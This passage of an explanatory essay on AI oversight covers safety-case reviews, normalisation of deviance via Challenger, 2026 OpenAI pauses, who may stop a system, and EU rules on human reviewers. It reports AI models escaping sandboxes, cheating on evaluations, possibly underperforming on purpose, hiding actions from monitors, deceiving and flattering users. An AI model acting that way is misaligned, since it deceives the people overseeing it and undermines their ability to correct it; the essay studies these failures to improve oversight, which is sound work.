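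The reviewers also judged the tests to be moderately good evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and a model that deliberately underperforms would look less capable than it is.

DeepMind clarified the intended main claim before the review began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review includes no response from the company. DeepMind could fairly argue that the reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research exercise. The reviewers say they could not tell which it was. They also praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

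### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring this kind of documentation earlier in a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

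The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, measure how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set limits that block further progress. A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external use of models. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

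In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to decide when a company must stop. He writes that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on disputed judgements while companies face strong pressure to continue. He expects dangerous development to go ahead anyway, with a stamp of approval. He also argues that if companies lose permission to deploy when a model misbehaves, they have less reason to run tests in which it might misbehave.

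Zvi Mowshowitz views OpenAI's proposal more favourably in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubts it would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

The DeepMind review supports part of Westover's criticism, since six people found serious gaps in an argument they considered unusually clear. If the developer has the burden of proof, such gaps should count against deployment, because an inconclusive case fails. The developer would also have less incentive to avoid tests, as it would have nothing to support its case without results. Westover's objection is harder to answer if companies or auditors shift the burden of proof when it becomes inconvenient, as happened before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

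### When anomalies become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of these seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. Their design had not allowed for any such damage, but after analysing it they concluded that the joint had enough safety margin and a backup seal, and approved further flights. They compared later damage with what earlier flights had survived, and gradually accepted more of it.

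Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from what they expected because no disaster follows. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and each approval made the next seem reasonable. Engineers who opposed the final launch had accepted damage on earlier flights. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

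A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The record made a very high risk unlikely, but it could not show that the risk was low enough to fly a crew.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather was forecast for the morning. They feared that the O-rings would stiffen and seal too slowly. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. One of them, Robert Lund, later told the presidential commission that Thiokol had found itself having to prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of having to prove that it was safe, as it normally did.

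Something similar could happen with AI agents that repeatedly leave their sandboxes without causing damage. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many failures of AI systems become part of normal work before anyone recognises them as hazards. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. The gap can widen each time the system works satisfactorily, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The article proposes a framework but presents no new data, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

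Thresholds can shift in the same way. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it performed worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a sudden decline. But if each new model is only slightly worse than the last, all of them might pass, so a developer also needs a fixed minimum.

### The problem of hindsight

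Normalisation of deviance is much easier to see after an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them. Vaughan recognised this problem and described the signals about the O-rings as mixed, weak or routine when the engineers received them. For example, a flight with damage might be followed by one without any.

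Published case studies are a biased sample, because organisations also get used to many anomalies that really are harmless, and these rarely get written up. Engineers have to be able to investigate an anomaly, decide that it doesn't matter and carry on. A history of accepted anomalies is therefore a reason to re-examine the evidence, but it does not by itself show that a disaster is coming. Outsiders also cannot use it to explain the advice in June to let the OpenAI run continue, because they do not know whether the responders had grown used to such alerts or simply misread this one.

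When Thiokol engineers and NASA managers discussed how cold affected the shuttle's O-rings, they concentrated on earlier flights with O-ring damage, which had launched in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission added the flights without damage, which made the danger easier to see. It found damage on only 4 of the 21 flights launched at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every flight launched below that temperature. As with METR's scoring of cheating, the choice of which cases to leave out changed what the rest appeared to show.

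Before a test or launch, an organisation can write down which result would be a reason to stop. If people later want to accept a worse result, they have to justify the change openly. They may have good reasons, but others can see that the standard has changed.

### Expertise and independent review

Reading the shuttle data correctly took statistical skill as well as knowledge of rubber seals. Interpreting AI test results takes a similar mix of skills. METR's staff had to understand software well enough to recognise that Sol was cheating, and measurement well enough to see how the cheating affected the estimate. Interpreting an alert from a running system also requires someone who knows what the system is supposed to do, and often a security specialist. Few people know all of this, so the company has to bring together people with different expertise before the decision is due.

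Barrett and colleagues found that reviewers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety engineering spotted more problems on their first reading. The team's combined notes from that reading already included many of the weaknesses it later analysed in detail. A company with little time could therefore ask several specialists to spend a day reading a safety case separately, and would probably learn a good deal.

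Independent reviewers have less reason than the developer to want a system to pass. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe, to counter its developers' tendency to look for evidence that it was safe. They also recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment. Outsiders may question assumptions that everyone inside the company has stopped noticing, which makes them a partial remedy for normalisation of deviance.

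The value of outside evaluations depends on access and time. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on Sol before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

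A single round of comments in the DeepMind review took about four person-months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra very soon after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled it less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. At that pace, reviewers who start when a model is finished may still be reviewing it when its successor is ready. They would need to start during development, when the developer can still change the system but the evidence is incomplete.

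## Who has the authority to stop a system, and why they may not use it

Correctly interpreting a warning has no effect until someone with the authority to stop the system uses that authority. Suppose the hospital's night engineer is certain at 3 a.m. that the agent is leaking patient records. Stopping the agent will also take down the appointment system, and the head of IT, who normally approves shutdowns, is asleep. What the engineer does next depends largely on what the hospital decided months earlier. *Navigating the Complexities of Human Oversight for AI* (Uba and Böhmann, 2025) reviewed research on how organisations set up oversight and concluded that it takes managerial as well as technical capabilities.

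### What a stop requires

The hospital needs decision rights, a written assignment of who may stop, restrict or restart the agent. These have to cover every hour the agent runs, so if the head of IT is unavailable at night, the engineer on duty needs the authority. The hospital also needs a trigger, a condition chosen in advance that calls for a stop, such as any patient record leaving the network. Without one, the engineer has to decide during the shift how much suspicion justifies a stop, and defend that decision afterwards.

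People who stop a system in good faith need protection in case the alarm was false or the problem was their own fault. Landau and Chisholm, in *The Arrogance of Optimism* (1995), describe a sailor on the US aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended the sailor at a ceremony on deck.

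Someone also has to decide when the agent may run again, and on what evidence. Without a restart rule, a stop may last only until a department complains about its appointments. Staff may also hesitate to stop the agent if nobody knows how the stop would end.

For major decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group's advice is not binding, and the leaders who can reject it are also responsible for products and revenue. There is a case for this, since advisers with a veto but no responsibility for the product might block too much. A committee is also poorly suited to responding to an alert at night. Other developers' published policies often leave it unclear who has the final say, and in many of them the company says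 only that it "may consider" a pause.

### Visible costs and invisible benefits

When someone stops a system, everyone can see the idle computers, the late release and the annoyed colleagues, but often nobody can tell whether the stop prevented any harm.

Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of pointing to a real danger that would cost the company $100 million, and stopping the system costs $2 million. The company should stop it, because the expected loss from continuing is $5 million. But on average, 19 out of 20 such stops will be unnecessary. A manager who follows this policy will look wrong nearly every time, and colleagues may doubt even the justified stop, because it prevented the disaster that would have shown the danger was real.

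The manager, however, may personally lose less by letting the system run. Suppose ordering a stop costs the manager 10% of a year's bonus, while a disaster would cost the whole bonus, but only half the time, because the blame often falls on someone else. With a 5% chance of disaster, continuing costs the manager an average of 2.5% of the bonus (5% × 50%), a quarter of what stopping costs. As with the reviewers who skip checks, the company can get the wrong result without anyone being careless.

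The manager would stop the system if there were no penalty for an unnecessary stop. Making the penalty for a disaster more than four times as large would have the same effect, but it would also give the manager a reason to hide the warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the evidence the company weighed before the release. Automated tests and an A/B test, in which some users try the new version while others keep the old one, had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

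Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on figures that looked good rather than on a feeling that its testers could not quantify, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated results over the testers. He was writing after the event, though, and testers may have vague misgivings before many harmless releases, so a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything.

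A better criticism is that OpenAI discounted the testers' doubts because of an A/B test that had almost no bearing on them. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over qualitative concerns, even if A/B tests look good. This gives testers' doubts a formal role, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt justifies blocking a launch.

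### Employees who warned about monitoring

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based on messages the newspaper saw. Executives told the employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times, which republished the article.

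By the newspaper's account, the executives received the warning, answered it and put the schedule first, so "ignored" may not be the best word. The process, according to this account, failed at the decision. The problem described in the warning also resembles the gap that mattered in July, when OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on its hacking evaluations. If the emails were about that gap, the company already had the remedy. But outsiders cannot tell how specific the emails were, or how many other warnings the executives received that turned out not to matter.

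Warning an employer can also cost the employee money. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts that for years OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or else lose shares that often made up most of their pay. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after they became public.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The article does not connect the dismissals to safety warnings. Even so, colleagues who don't know the details may become more cautious about what they share and with whom.

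### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same period and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had overseen the reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson argues that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture.

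Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He traced the approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

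Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's error does not lead to disaster. He asks them to use the expertise of people who have kept aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with that experience. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones. He expects stronger incentives for safety to come only from outside the companies.

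Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of the criticism, saying that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment because it had given companies permission to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment.

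Brundage answered that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but should not ship flaws they already know about. By this test, the sycophantic update is a borderline case, since testers had noticed something but could not say what. Running the July evaluations without monitors is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew it had left them off and learned nothing about the models by doing so.

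Robinson had unusually good access to the evidence, and his former colleague Achiam describes him as sober and without preconceptions about AI catastrophe. But his essay is one person's account from one company, and it cannot show how many failures a different culture would have prevented.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI responded to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had done so at least four times that year.

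| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model, before 20 July | The model got round its sandbox | Nothing |
| Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks in summer | Astra's hacking ability and wider signs of misalignment | The Hugging Face breach |
| Its most advanced reinforcement learning, for 11 days in September | A research model reached the internet | The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's report on it |
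| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September | Poor results on alignment tests, including more deception | All of the above |

These stops could show that OpenAI is able to halt its own work, or only that it reacts to bad publicity, and the summer pause fits both explanations. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the Critical threshold, which it could not rule out for Astra. Altman also denied that the decision was about a single incident (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). But *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the slowdown as a consequence of the sandbox escape. The Astra assessment and the escape happened within weeks of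 each other, so the timing doesn't show which one led to the pause.

The cause of the September pause is also disputed. OpenAI cited the research model's escape, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to earlier incidents that the company had just disclosed.

The first and last rows of the table are better evidence of capacity, because OpenAI acted on information that only it had. But both stops required relatively little sacrifice. The first affected a limited number of employees, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, releasing a model that OpenAI knew to be more deceptive than its predecessor would have carried an obvious risk to its reputation. OpenAI can evidently stop a system, but it has not yet shown that it would make a large sacrifice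 to do so after a year without incidents.

OpenAI's restarts have been less orderly than its stops. It restored access to the long-running model after replaying a small set of cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company had no formal standard for this decision. The objection is fair, because "considerably more" is not a threshold that anyone could have checked.

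Before restarting in October, OpenAI ran a harder test, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its training environments, and it fixed the unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the problems. Both kinds of problem had played a part in July. These discoveries showed some of the pause's benefit, which is a good reason to investigate during any stop. However, OpenAI again decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and had not verified OpenAI's fix.

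### When a company changes its commitments

A promise to stop at a certain threshold is useful because the company makes it before it knows what it would lose by stopping. But the company can usually change the promise. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework that had called for the pause. Most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

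Anthropic made a more controversial change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge had been in place since 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

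Anthropic argued that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In the earlier calculation, the downsides of stopping include any harm a rival does with the lead it gains. These downsides could outweigh the benefits even for a company that cares only about safety.

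Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME he was concerned that without a clear threshold the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A promise to pause also matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close behind. The new policy releases Anthropic from pausing in that situation and lets Anthropic judge how close its rivals are.

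In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that a company would break under pressure gives false assurance, and revising it publicly at least lets others object. Companies can also abandon commitments quietly. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it.

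### A default to pause

OpenAI's new incident rules address several of these weaknesses. Its technical report describes triggers graded by severity, each with its own response. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security. The rules are also meant to specify which teams must take part, and who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

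The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff have 30 minutes from the page to rule out a real problem. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

The default matters because half an hour is often too short to find out what happened. Suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts, 20 of them real. Within 30 minutes, responders confirm five of the real ones and show that 40 others are false, which leaves 55 unresolved, including 15 real ones. If the company keeps a system running unless the danger is proven, the 15 unconfirmed real problems continue. If it pauses the system unless the alert is proven false, it pauses 60 times and stops all 20 real problems, but 40 of the pauses are unnecessary. The 55 extra pauses are worthwhile if leaving a real problem running does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a pause.

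The default also means that someone like the manager with the bonus has almost nothing to lose personally by stopping a run, because a responder who pauses one has only followed the rule. The deadline helps too, since the new rule would have required the responders who took five and a half hours on 19 July to pause the runs within 30 minutes of being paged.

The rule would also have been awkward to apply to the alert of 27 June. The agents' message board and their route into the network would match two of the new triggers, and the alert was accurate, so nobody could have shown it was false. But in a test that asks agents to hack, a tired responder might record an accurate but expected alert as a false alarm. The rule would not have applied if the alert had been rated less severe.

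If severe alerts trigger pauses and the pauses become a nuisance, the easiest way to have fewer of them is to rate fewer alerts as severe. The people who assign the ratings therefore need the same protection from schedule pressure as those who stop the runs.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Robinson's comparison with reactors and airports touches on an older dispute over whether good organisation can make dangerous technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that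 one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

OpenAI ran its package service partly as a protection, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public software sites directly, but the service became the agents' main route to the internet.

Perrow also argued that in a complex system, the people closest to a problem need the freedom to work out what is happening, while a tightly coupled system needs central control so that everyone responds at once in a prescribed way. He doubted that an organisation could do both. OpenAI's default leans towards central control, since responders can use their own judgement only if they can prove their case in 30 minutes.

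A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues studied air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how these high-reliability organisations kept accidents rare. Their leaders valued safety as highly as output, staff trained constantly and checked one another's work, and managers rewarded people for reporting errors. At busy moments, authority passed from the most senior people to those who knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt a landing. The organisations had partly escaped Perrow's dilemma, because people who shared the same training and priorities could act independently without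 working against one another.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for the Berkeley group, since the military had money, discipline, backup systems and its leaders' full attention. Sagan still found a long series of near-accidents.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

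Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He added that organisations often failed to learn from such events because the people involved had reasons to hide them or play them down. Defenders of the Berkeley research can reply that no nuclear weapon went off by accident, and that somebody did stop the planes. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it includes no estimate of how soon an accident should happen.

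Applied to AI developers, Perrow's theory predicts that when thousands of agents run on shared services, agents will keep escaping by routes nobody expected, even at a conscientious company, and that some of those routes will run through the safeguards. If it is right, the best remedies are to cut connections, slow the work down or not do the most dangerous work. OpenAI's move to train and test its models offline is one such remedy.

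The Berkeley research predicts that a developer will have markedly fewer serious incidents than its rivals if it rewards people who report small failures, brings in experts from other fields and lets any responder stop a run. But the organisations studied mostly used technology they understood well, and avoided learning by trial and error where an error could be fatal. A company that replaces its best model every few months meets neither condition. Both theories therefore predict more accidents under present practices, but differ on whether reforms like Robinson's could prevent most of them.

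OpenAI's September escape offers some evidence for both sides. The containment failed again only weeks after the company had strengthened it, as Perrow would expect, but staff noticed within minutes and paused the work, as the Berkeley group would hope. A fairer comparison would need the rate of serious incidents per run at several companies with different practices. If Sagan is right about why organisations fail to learn, companies will undercount their own near-accidents.

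## Laws that require a human reviewer, and what the reviewer achieves

The law sometimes requires companies and public bodies to have a person check a computer's decisions. In the European Union, both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) call for human involvement in some decisions that seriously affect people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment. It is easier to write a law that makes an organisation appoint a reviewer than one that makes the reviewer effective.

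### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The rules divide the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis published by In Principle, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it in use and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, interrupt the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight should be proportionate to the risk. For remote biometric identification,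 such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two qualified people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

This list largely overlaps with the steps from attention to execution. But Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to do these things, so a working stop button can satisfy it even if pressing the button would ruin the reviewer's career.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. At a bank that uses AI to assess loans, the reviewer would need to know enough about credit to recognise a bad assessment, and enough about the system to know where it tends to go wrong. The reviewer would also need the power to approve a loan the system would refuse. Article 26 does not mention time, but a reviewer with 15 seconds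 per application would hardly have the necessary support.

Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This could help an employee who wants to stop a system but fears the consequences, because they can point to a legal duty. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

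In Principle points out that the Act specifies what kind of person must oversee a system but never expressly requires deployers to oversee it. Read literally, the Act might let a deployer assign nobody. In Principle rejects this reading because the Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary for safety, and because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures. In Principle is probably right, but its interpretation makes the deployer's duty depend partly on how well the provider wrote the instructions.

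None of these duties applies yet, so there is no practical experience of whether Articles 14 and 26 produce better reviewers. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training, so organisations now have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

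### The older rule in the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

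Article 22 covers any automated processing, including simple formulas that fall outside the AI Act because they are not AI. Unlike the AI Act, however, it applies only when the decision is "solely" automated. An organisation could therefore try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result without reading it.

Regulators and courts have tried to close this loophole. The UK's data protection regulator states that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has rubber-stamped it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank can therefore no longer be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a clerk make the final decision. But someone still has to establish how heavily the clerk relied on the score, which is difficult from outside the bank.

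### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world, and says they all assume that people can oversee algorithms. A government that permits a risky algorithm on condition that a person supervises it must believe the supervision works, but the documents rarely cite evidence that it does.

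The second premise is that human oversight usually doesn't work. Twenty of the documents restrict only fully automated decisions, so having a person rubber-stamp the algorithm's output is enough to avoid the restriction. Another 14 rely on human discretion, but people often use discretion badly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly override algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest measures such as explaining the algorithm's output to the reviewer, which has not reliably helped people catch the algorithm's errors.

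The third premise is that an ineffective safeguard can still reassure people, and so help a flawed system gain acceptance. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and that a court worried about the program's accuracy should have examined it.

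Fourth, the reviewer takes the blame. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to introduce the system.

Green concludes that lawmakers should stop treating a human reviewer as enough reason to permit a risky system. The second premise has the most evidence, including the experiments on pilots and doctors. The third and fourth depend more on individual cases. Green does not estimate how many agencies would have rejected a bad algorithm if they could not have promised human oversight.

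### Testing the reviewer before the system goes live

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, suitability would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He does not want to remove the human and let algorithms decide alone.

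| | Algorithm less trustworthy | Algorithm more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision needs little judgement** | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | The algorithm mostly decides, and too much human involvement may do harm |
| **Decision needs much judgement** | People decide alone | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test them together before the system goes live. Developers would start with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeat them with the professionals who will do the job. After the launch, the agency would monitor how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts,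 already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

When Green did his survey, no policy, including the draft AI Act, required agencies to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. His proposal to require such tests would fill an important gap, because an accurate algorithm and a well-qualified reviewer can still perform poorly together. A laboratory test would probably overstate how well reviewers perform, though, because they would know they were being watched and would not be facing their hundredth case of the day. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the test.

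### Whether an imperfect reviewer is better than none

Against Green, one could argue that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than no reviewer, provided the reviewer removes more errors than they introduce. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions about welfare payments and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45. The agency ends up with 115 wrong decisions. If the reviewer overturned only 2% of the correct decisions, or 18, there would be 88 wrong decisions.

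In general, if e is the algorithm's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and w the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The condition gets harder to meet as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer corrected three of them, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than three of the 990 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

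Counting all errors equally may be the wrong test, however, because wrongly stopping a poor family's income does more damage than paying someone a little too much. An agency could therefore let reviewers reverse only decisions that go against the claimant. Reviewers' mistakes would then cost the agency money, but no family would lose its income because of a reviewer.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period in which a software fault had produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Green acknowledges this result. The staff had their own information about the family,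 so they could notice a score that didn't fit, whereas a radiologist and an image-reading AI look at the same picture.

The rule requiring a supervisor's approval also shows how an agency can discourage reviewers from correcting the errors it wants them to catch, because it makes disagreeing with the algorithm more work than agreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify each decision in their own words. If reviewers had to do this when they agreed as well as when they disagreed, agreeing would also take some effort.

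A second objection is that human review lets people appeal. Unlike in routine checking, the person affected can then supply facts the algorithm never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. Green replies that people must first suffer the harm, then know they can ask for a review, and then wait for the outcome. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. The appeals matter a great deal to those 60, but the other 940 get nothing unless the agency uses the rulings to correct the system.

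### An experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending

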